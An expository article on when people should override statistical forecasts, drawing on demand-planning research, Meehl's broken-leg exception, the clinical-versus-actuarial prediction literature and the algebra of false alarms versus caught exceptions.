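# Judgmental overrides of statistical forecasts and the broken-leg exception

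## Statistical forecasts, human adjustments and how they are scored

A judgmental override is a change that a person makes to a model's output before an organisation acts on it. Much of what researchers know about the practice comes from demand forecasting, in which a company estimates how much of each product it will sell so that it can decide how much to make, order and ship. An employee reviews the statistical model's forecast and may replace it. Defenders of this practice point out that the employee sometimes has a decisive fact that the model lacks. In the standard example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema does not account for the leg he has just broken. But employees also change forecasts when they have no such fact, and the two kinds of change look alike on the screen.

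### From sales history to final forecast

Companies forecast sales by stock-keeping unit, or SKU, a single product line that they stock separately. A large firm has thousands of SKUs. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), a study of four supply-chain companies, describes a British retailer that employed four forecasters to produce more than 26,000 forecasts a week. Four people cannot consider that many forecasts individually, so software produces an initial forecast for each SKU, called the system forecast. It extends past sales forward, often by exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent sales count for more than old ones. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), an encyclopedic review of the field, reports that simple methods like this did as well as more complicated ones in the early public forecasting competitions, although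 machine learning took the top two places in a later one.

Demand planners, the employees responsible for these numbers, then review them, usually in a regular round of meetings called sales and operations planning, where sales, marketing and operations staff share what they have heard. Marketing might report a price cut planned for the first week of June. The planner estimates how many extra units the price cut will sell and adds them to the system forecast, and managers approve the total. This total is the final forecast, which goes to purchasing and production. The adjustment is the final forecast minus the system forecast, so it is positive if the planner raised the number and negative if the planner lowered it. The pharmaceutical company in Fildes and Goodwin's study held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

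Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues report in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* that supply-chain companies most commonly forecast demand by having a planner adjust a system forecast. In a survey of 149 forecasters, most of them American, half of the forecasts combined a statistical method with judgment, a quarter came from judgment alone and a quarter from a statistical method alone. Newer software has not eliminated the review step, though a person may no longer perform it. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), an agent built on a large language model revises the system forecast, using only a restricted set of actions and attaching evidence to each.

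### Why planners change the number

Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal note from the same survey, in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, that promotions are the most important reason for adjusting forecasts. Any one product is rarely promoted, so its sales history gives a model little to learn from, and many companies use a simple baseline model that leaves promotions out. A planner who knows that a promotion is coming has private information, meaning anything with predictive value that the planner knows and the model does not use. Raising the forecast is then clearly reasonable, but it is harder to decide how far to raise it, because the planner may have little to go on beyond the last promotion and the marketing department's enthusiasm.

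A large error in the previous forecast can also prompt planners to adjust the next one (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*). If the model forecast sales of 400 last month and customers bought 600, a planner may doubt this month's forecast of 400. Sometimes the doubt is justified because the product has become more popular. But sales also contain noise, which is variation that no available information predicts, and a single large error looks much the same whether it comes from noise or from a real change in demand.

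People are good at explaining noise after the fact. In the review meetings that Fildes and Goodwin observed in 2007, staff could find a reason for nearly every swing in a sales graph. They said customers had stocked up ahead of a price rise, but had not done so the year before because interest rates were high. Fildes and Goodwin connect this to what psychologists call the illusion of control. Adjusting feels like skilled work, so forecasters come to believe that skill can predict random movements. They also saw many very small changes, which they compare to a calling card left to show that somebody had been doing the job. A consultant told them that people in these meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early and accept the later ones unchanged as they tire. This evidence is anecdotal but troubling, because a product's place on the agenda has no bearing on its sales unless the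 eventful products happen to come first.

Some companies have made adjustment compulsory. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) describes how the mattress maker Tempur-Pedic stopped requiring its salespeople to adjust every statistical forecast and instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer. Frivolous changes then became less common.

Stock targets can also influence forecasts. A demand forecast estimates what customers will buy, whereas a demand plan also accounts for how much stock the company wants to hold. The two differ because running out of stock and holding too much have different costs. A shop that wants enough stock to meet all demand in 98.5% of periods has to hold far more than it expects to sell in a typical period. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reviews experiments in which forecasters let such targets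 raise their forecasts even when they were told to give the most likely demand and paid for accuracy. In the survey of forecasters, 63.9% thought that forecasting too little cost more than forecasting too much. The British retailer's staff openly combined forecasting with stock planning. They might raise a system forecast of 500 to 550 because 550 units would cover all but extreme demand, and they still called the result a forecast. That may have been a sensible stock level, but anyone who scores it as a prediction of sales will conclude that the planners were bad at predicting.

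### Scoring an adjustment

Scoring usually starts with the absolute percentage error, which is the gap between forecast and actual sales, ignoring its sign, divided by actual sales. Suppose the system forecast is 100 units, a planner raises it to 130, and customers buy 110. The system forecast missed by 10 units, or 9.1% of sales. The final forecast missed by 20 units, or 18.2%. The planner was right that sales would exceed 100, but raised the forecast so far that the error doubled.

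Let *d* be actual sales minus the system forecast, which is the adjustment that would have made the forecast exact. An adjustment reduces the error only if it has the same sign as *d* and is less than twice as large. Here *d* was +10, so any increase below 20 units would have helped, but the planner added 30. An adjustment with the wrong sign always increases the error. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, a forecaster raises a forecast of 600 units to 650 and sales come in at 580, so the error grows from 20 units to 70.

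To judge many adjustments together, an analyst has to summarise the errors in one figure, and the choice of figure can change the conclusion. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the errors, while the median takes the middle one. In the invented example below, five products each sell 100 units, so errors in units and in per cent are the same.

| Product | System forecast | Final forecast | System error | Final error |
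|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 20% | 24% |
| B | 80 | 76 | 20% | 24% |
| C | 120 | 124 | 20% | 24% |
| D | 120 | 124 | 20% | 24% |
| E | 220 | 140 | 120% | 40% |
| **Mean** | | | **40%** | **27.2%** |
| **Median** | | | **20%** | **24%** |

The planner improved the forecasts by almost 13 percentage points when measured by the mean, but made them 4 points worse when measured by the median. The results differ because the planner made four pointless adjustments and one excellent correction (perhaps the retailer had cancelled a promotion for product E), which barely affects the median. The case for overrides rests on rare, large corrections like this one, so the median can hide their benefit. However, a single extreme error can distort the mean, and such errors occur easily for products with tiny sales. For example, a forecast of 10 for an item that sells 2 has an error of 400%.

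Percentage errors also tend to penalize high forecasts more than low ones, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. Percentage errors are undefined when an item has no sales. Petropoulos and colleagues call the range of available error measures "bewildering".

Bias is the average signed error, forecast minus actual, so misses in opposite directions cancel. Two forecasts that miss by +20 and −20 together have zero bias, even though both are poor. A persistent positive bias means that the company keeps forecasting more than it sells, as pressure from sales targets would produce.

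None of these figures shows whether an error was good or bad for a given product, since some products, such as soap, are easier to forecast than others, such as umbrellas. Gilliland's remedy is to compare each step of the process with the one before it, beginning with a naive forecast, which assumes that next period's sales will equal the last period's. In his illustration, the naive forecast has a MAPE of 50%, the statistical model 40% and the final forecast, after management's changes, 42%. The final forecast is 8 points better than the naive one, but the model had reduced the error by 10 points and management's changes raised it by 2. Gilliland calls such a difference forecast value added. For the human step, it is the error of the system forecast minus the error of the final forecast, so a positive figure means that the change helped. In the example of 100, 130 and 110, it is 9.1 minus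 18.2, or −9.1 percentage points. Gilliland warns that small differences may be due to chance, and a single adjustment is not enough to judge a planner.

The measure also doesn't show how much money a forecast makes or saves. *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026) points out that a better prediction is worth something to a business only if it changes a decision that someone can carry out, and changes the consequences too. If a shop orders in pallets of 60, it will order two pallets whether the forecast is 100 or 110, so the more accurate forecast earns it no extra money.

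### The older contest between experts and formulas

Long before companies had forecasting software, psychologists were debating whether experts or formulas predict better. They called it clinical prediction when an expert weighs the evidence mentally, and statistical (or actuarial, or mechanical) prediction when a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table, combines it. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison to the sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his offence and his record, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts were slightly better than this crude tally at predicting which men would succeed on parole but much worse at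 predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

A 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin bears more closely on overrides. Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two numbers, an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, as well as interest and personality tests, a preliminary interviewer's notes, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and an interview of their own. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men, so having information that the equation left out gave them no advantage.

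Meehl's 1954 book drew on about 20 studies comparing statistical predictions with clinicians' predictions. By Grove and Meehl's count, the statistical method equalled or beat the clinician in every one. Meehl had at first scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics were inflated and it should have been a tie. Grove and colleagues later pooled 136 studies on health and human behaviour in a meta-analysis. Grove and Meehl report that 64 favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinician. A method counted as better only if its margin was at least about the difference between 60% and 50% correct. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but the 8 exceptions had nothing obvious in common. In a second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and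 colleagues in 2006, 52% of 48 predictions favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the clinician. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) includes the results of both meta-analyses.

Recht thinks that clinicians can't beat statistical rules, almost by definition, because of the way the contest is set up. Both get the same data and are scored on their average success. If the future resembles the past, the best policy is to predict each case from how often past cases with the same data turned out a given way. A statistical rule does this, so a clinician can at most match it. The argument holds when the data include the decisive facts, but in the broken-leg case they don't.

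These tallies compare a person who predicts every case with a formula that predicts every case, so they don't show whether overrides help. A person who can override the formula sees its forecast first and can leave it unchanged. Suppose that 95 of 100 forecasts are for ordinary cases and 5 are for exceptional ones. The formula misses by 10 units on each ordinary case and by 60 on each exceptional one, while a planner working alone misses by 15 and 20. The average error is 12.5 for the formula and 15.25 for the planner. If the planner overrides the formula only on the 5 exceptional cases, the average error falls to 10.5.

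Clinicians had told Grove and Meehl that they used both a formula and their own judgment, but Grove and Meehl dismissed this answer because the two methods sometimes disagree. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject him. They are right that one prediction has to prevail. A person who overrules the formula at every disagreement ends up with exactly their own predictions, so the tallies comparing judgment with formulas apply in full. Only people who overrule it selectively and pick the right cases could escape that result.

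The findings on clinical prediction also may not fully apply to demand forecasting. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a 1992 study by Sanders and Ritzman in which experienced warehouse planners did about as well as a statistical forecast on steady series and better on highly variable ones. It also describes work by Blattberg and Hoch, who in 1990 examined forecasts from five companies and found that experts and models were about equally accurate and that a combination of the two was more accurate than either. Demand forecasts can be combined this way because they are quantities, unlike decisions about admission to dental school. But a combination with fixed weights treats every case alike, whereas a planner who can override forecasts chooses which ones to change and by how much. Blattberg and Hoch's result suggests that the experts knew something their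 models had missed, but it doesn't show whether they would have known when to use that knowledge.

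## Meehl's broken-leg case and what makes an exception genuine

Meehl gave an example of knowledge that should override a formula in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and returned to it in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* A sociologist's equation for predicting whether people will go to the cinema gives Professor X a .90 probability of going tonight. If his doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible sociologist would stop expecting him to go.

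The equation leaves broken legs out because they are rare. A sociologist who studies several hundred people may not meet anyone with a broken leg, and without such cases, no statistical method can estimate the effect from the sociologist's data.

Yet people trust the doctor's news without any figures on how often professors with broken legs see films. Meehl explains this by placing a broken leg in a larger class, immobilising injuries, whose effects everyone knows. People have seen such injuries stop shopping trips, football matches and holidays, so they don't need a study of cinema-going. The override therefore rests on past cases, as the equation does, but ones that nobody studying cinema audiences would have thought to collect.

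A broken-leg exception is a case in which a rare, verifiable fact absent from the model makes its prediction clearly wrong. Grove and Meehl point out that there are many different facts of this kind, such as the professor being snowed in or in jail, and that together they may affect a sizeable share of cases. Grove and Meehl called this problem one of the main things clinical psychologists should study.

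### The four conditions

Anyone who disagrees with a formula can claim to have spotted a broken leg. In the 1957 article Meehl names four features of the real one that most such claims lack:

1. The fact is objective. Anyone who doubts that the leg is broken can look at the X-ray.
2. Its link to the outcome is close to perfect, and people of every background and school of thought can attest to it.
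3. It does not interact with other factors. A broken leg keeps people at home whether they are shy or sociable, so nobody has to work out how it combines with the professor's other traits.
4. The prediction needs no doubtful theory. Common experience is enough.

The original example falls slightly short of this standard, since a man on crutches can get to a cinema if he badly wants to see the film. Grove and Meehl's later version fits it better because their professor, whose predicted probability of going to the cinema is .84, is lying in a hip cast with a fractured thigh bone.

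Meehl contrasts the professor with a patient called Jones. A clinician believes the formula is wrong about Jones because Jones has a "mother problem". The clinician can only infer this problem from what Jones says and does, and a colleague might not find it. Even if both found it, people with difficult mothers turn out in many different ways, and how Jones turns out may depend as much on his marriage or his job. To predict anything from the problem, the clinician also needs a theory of personality that many psychologists reject. The claim therefore meets none of the four conditions. The clinician may still be right about Jones, but nobody has reason to trust his claim as they would trust the doctor's.

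A fact can also be objective without being a broken leg. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe how the psychology department at the University of Oregon screened graduate applicants by formula. Dawes had found that statistical screening could have removed 55% of the applicants the admissions committee rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. Before relying on this, he tested it on the next year's applicants. He told the committee it would see only those who had passed the screening, but secretly included some who had failed it and who had a particular strength that grades and test scores did not reflect. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission.

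According to Dawes and his co-authors, this was because for every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. Someone reading a single file sees an impressive fact that the formula left out and forgets that it left out similar facts in other files too. However, the test compared the formula with the committee's own ratings, not with how well the students later did, so it shows only that the committee did not find these strengths decisive.

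### The clinician's best defence

Meehl also set out the strongest case he could for a clinician who wants to overrule the formula on Jones. The clinician accepts that the formula has a success rate of .75 for patients like Jones. But the formula is then wrong for 25 in every 100, and nothing in it shows which 25. The clinician knows a good deal about Jones that the formula leaves out, and he concludes that Jones is one of the 25, which is consistent with the .75 success rate.

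A statistician will then ask how often patients with Jones's history turn out to be among the 25. The clinician replies that no such figure exists, because no other patient has had quite that history, and that he doesn't need one. Evidence can support a conclusion without being a frequency. A detective who finds a footprint, catches a lie and learns of a changed will may have good grounds to suspect the nephew, even though nobody has counted earlier cases with the same clues. Philosophers call the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis inductive probability, and they distinguish it from how often something happens.

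This is a respectable argument, and Meehl's reply does not depend on denying that inductive probability exists. The clinician makes such judgments about many patients, and each turns out right or wrong, so someone should record how confident he says he is each time and later whether he was right. Suppose he overrules a yes-or-no formula 40 times, says each time that he is 90% sure, and is right 18 times. He was then right in only 45% of these cases, and the formula would have been right in the other 22. People who rely on his judgments can now use that frequency, however he arrived at them.

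In the final paragraph of his 1954 book, which Recht quotes, Meehl argues that "always the actuary will have the final word". If a clinician protests that this case is different, or that he is surer this time, Meehl says the only rational response is to find out how often the clinician's guesses succeed when he feels that way, and to ignore him if he still does worse than the table.

The proposal is least practical for the clinicians who best follow Meehl's advice, because they build a record slowly. A clinician who overrules the formula twice a year will have only 20 cases after a decade, too few to tell a good judge of exceptions from a lucky one, while someone who overrules it every day will have a record within weeks. Clinicians need no record to act on a true broken leg, because a fact that meets the four conditions can already be trusted. The difficult cases are claims stronger than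 Jones's mother problem but weaker than a broken leg. For these, Meehl concluded in 1957 that a clinician should overrule the formula very seldom until he has proved himself.

Meehl had some evidence for being so strict. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* excerpts the book's account of a study by Melton, who had counsellors forecast the grades of college freshmen. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction beforehand, their own forecasts tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

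### Why a poor record can hide good exceptions

Grove and Meehl at first go further and argue that the exceptions clinicians think they see tend to be false. They infer this from the many studies in which clinicians failed to beat formulas. When a clinician and a yes-or-no formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases in which they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would have beaten the formulas overall.

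A page later they notice a gap in this argument. Clinicians also disagree with formulas when they have not spotted anything special. They may give the ordinary facts the wrong weights, or weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. These disagreements could be numerous enough to cancel the benefit of a few good exceptions.

In an invented example, a clinician and a formula disagree about 24 patients. Four are genuine broken-leg cases, and the clinician is right about all of them. The other 20 disagreements come from his poor weighting of the evidence, and he is right about only 7 of those. He is therefore right about 11 of the 24 and the formula about 13, so he loses the comparison even though he judged every genuine exception correctly. If a supervisor forbids him to override the formula in the four broken-leg cases but lets him keep overriding it in the other 20, he gets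 only 7 right. If he overrides it only in the four broken-leg cases, he gets 17 right and beats the formula.

Grove and Meehl recognise that talking clinicians out of their exceptions could therefore make their predictions less accurate. If research bore this out, they would teach clinicians that the formula generally does better than they do, but that they can occasionally improve on it by acting on clear-cut broken legs, with a high threshold for doing so. In 1996 they did not know of a single study that had addressed the question, although both sides had been arguing about broken legs for four decades.

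### Whether averages say anything about one person

Some opponents of formulas had a more basic objection, which was to applying group statistics to individuals. In a 1942 passage that Recht quotes, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport said the boy is certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and anyone who knew all the causes at work in his life could predict which. If he is right, every case is an exception, and a broken leg is just easier to see than most.

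Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a patient who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation and asks how often it works and how many people die of it. The physician answers that the patient is a unique individual and should not want to be a mere statistic. No patient should be satisfied with that answer. They also imagine a prisoner whom a mad dictator forces to play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers, one with live rounds in one of its six chambers and the other with live rounds in five. The prisoner will play only once, so he can't benefit from an average over many games, but he would be a fool not to care which gun he picks.

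Allport's opponents could also argue that uniqueness undermines clinical judgment. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who observed in 1952 that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is as useless as a statistician's table.

Allport may well have been right about causes, and someone who knew every cause would have no use for the 80%. But nobody at the parole hearing knows them all, and the Brier score can measure the effect of forecasting as if one did. It penalises a forecast by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a share *q* of a group reoffends and a forecaster gives everyone in it the probability *p*, the average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so saying 80% for each of Allport's delinquents gives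 the lowest penalty that a single figure can achieve, 0.16. An expert who instead declares each boy certain to reoffend or certain to go straight receives a penalty of 1 for every mistake, and so has to be right about more than 84% of them to do better.

Under any other scoring rule, too, the best single prediction for a group depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. Recht uses this to argue that statistical rules win almost by definition. He calls the idea metrical determinism, because the choice of measure determines the best way to predict.

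Grove and Meehl acknowledge a real problem behind Allport's complaint. A person belongs to many groups at once, and the frequencies differ between them. Their example is Meehl, who was then 75. An actuary estimating Meehl's chance of dying within a year can start with the figure for white men of 75. Heart valve damage from rheumatic fever raises it. He isn't overweight, walks five miles a day and has given up smoking, which lowers it, but an enlarged heart chamber raises it again. Each of these figures is correct for its own group.

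The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that is still large enough to give a stable figure. Grove and Meehl find this unsatisfactory because stability is a matter of degree and because groups shrink quickly as facts are added. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups.

The broken leg is an extreme case of this problem, but an unusually easy one to solve. The narrowest group, professors with broken legs on a Friday night, has no recorded members. But in nearly every wider group of badly injured people, the members stay at home, so it hardly matters which group the sociologist picks. The choice matters a great deal for Jones, because men with mother problems, men of his age and men with his test scores may all have different success rates, and the clinician has to choose among these rates or combine them by instinct. The professor is an exception because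 one fact about him puts him in a group whose members nearly all behave alike, not because he is unique.

Recht still thinks the actuary should not make the final decision. He argues that averages suit a bureaucracy, but someone affected by a decision cares more about their own outcome than about the average, and a doctor or judge with discretion may consider benefits that the score leaves out. This is a good reason to question what a formula is scored on. A judge might release a prisoner because his children need him, even though he is likely to reoffend, and no record of predictions could show that the judge was wrong. But a judge who releases him on the ground that he won't reoffend has made a prediction that Meehl's record-keeping applies to.

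### Harder cases in demand forecasting

The cinema example is easier than most of a demand planner's work because it has only two possible outcomes. The professor either goes or stays at home, so the broken leg settles the forecast. A demand planner has to enter a number, and an objective, important fact may show whether to raise or lower the forecast without showing by how much.

A supplier's strike sometimes qualifies as a broken-leg exception. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 1,000 units next month, the company has 300 in stock, and workers at the only factory that makes the product will be on strike all month. The company cannot sell more than 300, whatever the season or the price. The exception no longer holds if the strike might end early or another factory can fill the gap, because the planner then has to guess how many units will arrive. The strike also limits sales without changing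 demand, so if the planner records 300 as the month's demand, whoever plans production for the factory's reopening will order too little.

A promotion of a kind the company has run before is a weaker case, even though it is in the marketing calendar and everyone agrees that promotions raise sales. The size of the increase depends on the discount, the weather and what competitors are doing, so the fact interacts with others, and it isn't rare. If the last four promotions raised sales by 20%, 35%, 40% and 65%, the company has a small table of its own, and the planner should start from the average of 40%. Where the system forecast leaves promotions out, the lasting remedy is to add them to the model. Dawes and his co-authors recommend this for any variable that clinicians consider important, because its value can then be measured instead of assumed.

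A rumour that a competitor is about to launch a rival product does not qualify as a broken-leg exception, because nobody has verified it. A planner can check by asking a retailer whether the rival has booked shelf space. Even if the launch is confirmed, the planner must still judge whether the new product will take sales from this company or from others, and how many, and past launches may have gone both ways. A planner who adjusts the forecast before confirming the launch should at least make the adjustment smaller to reflect the doubt. If a launch would cut sales by 10% and has an even chance of happening, it justifies lowering the forecast by about 5%.

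A hunch contains no fact that others can check. A planner who says that a product "feels strong" may have noticed one, such as a buyer returning calls faster, and should then say what it was so that others can verify it. If there is no such fact, the hunch is in the same position as Jones's mother problem. Forecasters can still include it if testing shows that it helps predict sales. Dawes and colleagues say that analysts can test even an interviewer's liking or disliking of a candidate as a predictor, and a planner's "strong" or "weak", recorded every month before the sales come in, is no harder to test.

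A pandemic is the most misleading of these cases because it is certainly real and rare, but its effect on a given product is hard to predict. Shoppers may empty the shelves of one item and leave another unsold, and few people have lived through enough pandemics to know which in advance. Some consequences do meet Meehl's conditions. If the government closes every cinema, ticket sales will be zero, and no theory is needed to see that. For most other products, the planner has good reason to distrust the system forecast but no particular number to replace it with.

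### When the whole model is out of date

A pandemic also differs from a broken leg in that it can make a model wrong about everybody, as the equation would be if the town's only cinema burned down. Professor X's broken leg leaves the equation as accurate as ever for his colleagues. A model can also become obsolete slowly, as when people buy better televisions and each year fewer of them go out on a Friday. Overriding an obsolete model's forecasts one at a time is a poor substitute for repairing or replacing it.

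A genuine exception produces one large miss while the other forecasts stay about as accurate as before, whereas an outdated model tends to keep missing on many cases, often in the same direction. If a planner finds "exceptions" in 30 related products this month, all of them selling less than forecast, the market has probably changed.

Defenders of judgment sometimes argue for it in general on the grounds that a model is rigid, while an expert notices when circumstances change. Dawes and colleagues reply that this wrongly assumes that models can't be revised. Analysts can systematically update a model based on its mistakes, whereas clinicians often never learn how their patients fared, and those who do tend to think they knew all along.

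An analyst who suspects that the best equation changed at a particular date can test for the change. The analyst adds a variable that is 0 for cases before the date and 1 for cases after it, along with the product of that variable and each existing predictor. If a price cut used to raise sales by 20% and now raises them by 5%, the product term for price will capture the difference. If these extra terms make the predictions clearly better, the old equation no longer fits.

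An analyst can also overreact to new data, and Dawes and his co-authors give an example of how to avoid this. In 1980 the statistician Donald Rubin studied how 82 law schools should weight college grades and admission-test scores to predict students' performance. Because each school's figures for a single year were partly noise, he moved each school's weights part of the way towards the average for all the schools. On new data, the adjusted weights generally predicted better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the overall average.

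Many organisations do not update their prediction models often enough. Recht notes that technology companies retrain theirs constantly, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they lose their value within years. Someone who works with such a score has good reason to distrust it, but because the score is out of date, not because of anything particular to one patient.

Dawes and colleagues accept that deciding a model is out of date still takes judgment, but this judgment is about the whole set of predictions. They see little reason to endorse a clinician's judgment about one person when it has no connection to his judgments about anyone else. They advise people to "use their heads to improve their models".

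The advice is hardest to follow just after a sudden change, such as the start of a pandemic, because all of these methods need data from the new conditions and there are hardly any yet. In the meantime, somebody has to change the forecasts by hand. Even then, a planner who expects a chain of sandwich shops to lose half its customers while offices are closed should state that one assumption openly and apply it to the forecast for every sandwich, so that the planner can check it against a single week's sales.

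## How often and how well exceptions must be spotted for overrides to pay

A planner who spots every real exception can still make a company's forecasts worse by seeing exceptions that aren't there. Simple algebra shows how many such mistakes the planner can make before overriding does more harm than good.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose a formula gives a yes-or-no answer, and a person reviews every case and may reverse the answer. Let *p* be the share of cases that are exceptions, in which reversing the formula's answer is right. The person notices a share *h* of the exceptions and mistakes a share *f* of the ordinary cases for exceptions. A right override gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, compared with leaving the formula's answer alone, with both measured in the same unit, such as pounds.

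The person then makes right overrides in a share *p·h* of all cases and wrong ones in a share (1 − *p*)·*f*. When the person misses an exception, the formula's answer stands, so nothing changes. Overriding therefore pays if

*p·h·G* > (1 − *p*)·*f·L*

For example, let *p* be 1%, *h* 90% and *f* 5%. Among 10,000 cases there are 100 exceptions, and the person catches 90 of them. The person also wrongly overrides 5% of the 9,900 ordinary cases, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 overrides, about 15%, are justified. There are 5.5 wrong overrides for every right one, so *G* must be more than 5.5 times *L* for the overrides to help overall.

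It is easy to confuse the chance that someone with a condition shows a sign with the chance that someone with the sign has the condition. Meehl and Rosen noticed this mistake among their colleagues in 1955, as *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts. If most patients with a condition showed a sign, the colleagues tended to assume that most people with the sign had the condition. Many surgeons still neglect base rates to some degree, according to *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*. In its example, a patient has a 5% chance of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. A CT scan detects 85% of these fractures but also comes back positive for 25% of patients without one. Among 100 such patients, the scan correctly finds about 4 fractures and gives about 24 false alarms, so a patient with a positive scan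 has only a 15% chance of a fracture.

People who override formulas also remember selectively. Grove and Meehl say that clinicians focus on the formula's mistakes they could have prevented and neglect the correct predictions they would have spoiled.

When exceptions are rare, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every exception. If the person in the example learned to catch all 100 exceptions, the share of justified overrides would rise only from 15% to 17%. Halving their false alarms instead would raise it to 27%. Meehl's four conditions for a broken leg exclude most false alarms, but also some real exceptions. The table compares the original, lenient reviewer with an invented strict one, who catches only 30% of exceptions but wrongly overrides only 0.1% of ordinary cases.

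| Reviewer | Right overrides in 10,000 cases | Wrong overrides | Share justified | Net gain if *G* = *L* | Net gain if *G* = 10*L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 495 | 15% | −405*L* | +405*L* |
| Strict | 30 | 10 | 75% | +20*L* | +290*L* |

The strict reviewer is better when a missed exception and a false alarm do equal harm, but the lenient one is better when a missed exception does ten times as much. Grove and Meehl's advice to set a high threshold for overriding therefore suits predictions in which every mistake counts the same. Each override then either removes one mistake or adds one, so *G* equals *L* and more than half of the overrides must be right. Bail judges rarely meet that kind of standard. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

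When the stakes are unequal, the share of overrides that are justified has to exceed *L*/(*G* + *L*). Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether a diagnostic test is worth acting on. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg define a test's net benefit as *p·h* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·(*L*/*G*), in the notation used here. In their invented example, 10% of men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer have a dangerous tumour, and a doctor is willing to do up to 10 biopsies to find one. The doctor is therefore treating a missed tumour as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

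A second test detects 40% of the dangerous tumours and gives a false alarm for 10% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, it leads to 40 useful biopsies and 90 unnecessary ones. This means 31% of the biopsies are justified, and the doctor requires only 10%. The 90 unnecessary biopsies cancel the benefit of 10 useful ones, so the test is as good as one that finds 30 tumours with no unnecessary biopsies. If the doctor did a biopsy on every man, the 900 unnecessary ones would cancel the benefit of finding all 100 tumours.

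Vickers and colleagues also describe how to subtract the harm of a test from its benefit, and the burden of reviewing a formula's answers can be subtracted in the same way. If *G* is 10*L*, the lenient reviewer gains 405*L* over 10,000 cases, or about 0.04*L* per case. The review is worthwhile only if the burden of looking at a case is smaller than that.

### How many overrides can be right

Meehl pointed out that a clinician can be right about his exceptions only if he does not claim too many. The formula for patients like Jones fails in 25 of every 100 cases, so a perfect judge of exceptions would overrule it in only those 25. A clinician who overruled it in 40 cases would be wrong in at least 15 of them, and one who overruled it in 50 would be right in at most half. In general, if a yes-or-no formula fails in a share *u* of cases, anyone who overrules it in a share 2*u* or more can be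 right at most half the time.

The limit is lower in practice because nobody can foresee all 25 failures. Suppose the clinician could know the causes of only 5 of them. If he spots those 5 and picks his other overrides at random, he can expect to be wrong more often than right once he overrules 14 cases.

Watching for many kinds of rare exception does not solve this problem. Grove and Meehl observed that many different rare facts can add up to a sizeable group of exceptions, but false alarms add up too. Suppose a planner watches for 20 kinds of exception. Each kind occurs in 0.1% of cases, and the planner mistakenly sees it in 0.5% of ordinary cases. Exceptions then make up 2% of all cases, but about 9.5% of ordinary cases produce at least one false alarm. If the planner catches 90% of the exceptions, about 16% of the overrides are justified, compared with 15% for a planner who watches for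 only one kind.

An organisation can raise the share by choosing which cases people review. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, propose that a classifier should accept cases above one confidence threshold, reject those below another and send only those in between to a person. They find that beyond some point, extra review brings little benefit. If such a filter raised exceptions from 1% to 10% of the cases under review, and *h* and *f* stayed at 90% and 5%, two-thirds of the overrides would be justified.

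This works when the classifier's prediction has low confidence, but predictions for broken-leg cases can have high confidence. The sociologist's equation gave a high-confidence prediction for Professor X, so a filter based on confidence might never have sent his case to anybody. To find broken legs, an organisation has to select cases using facts from outside the model, such as a list of suppliers whose workers have voted to strike.

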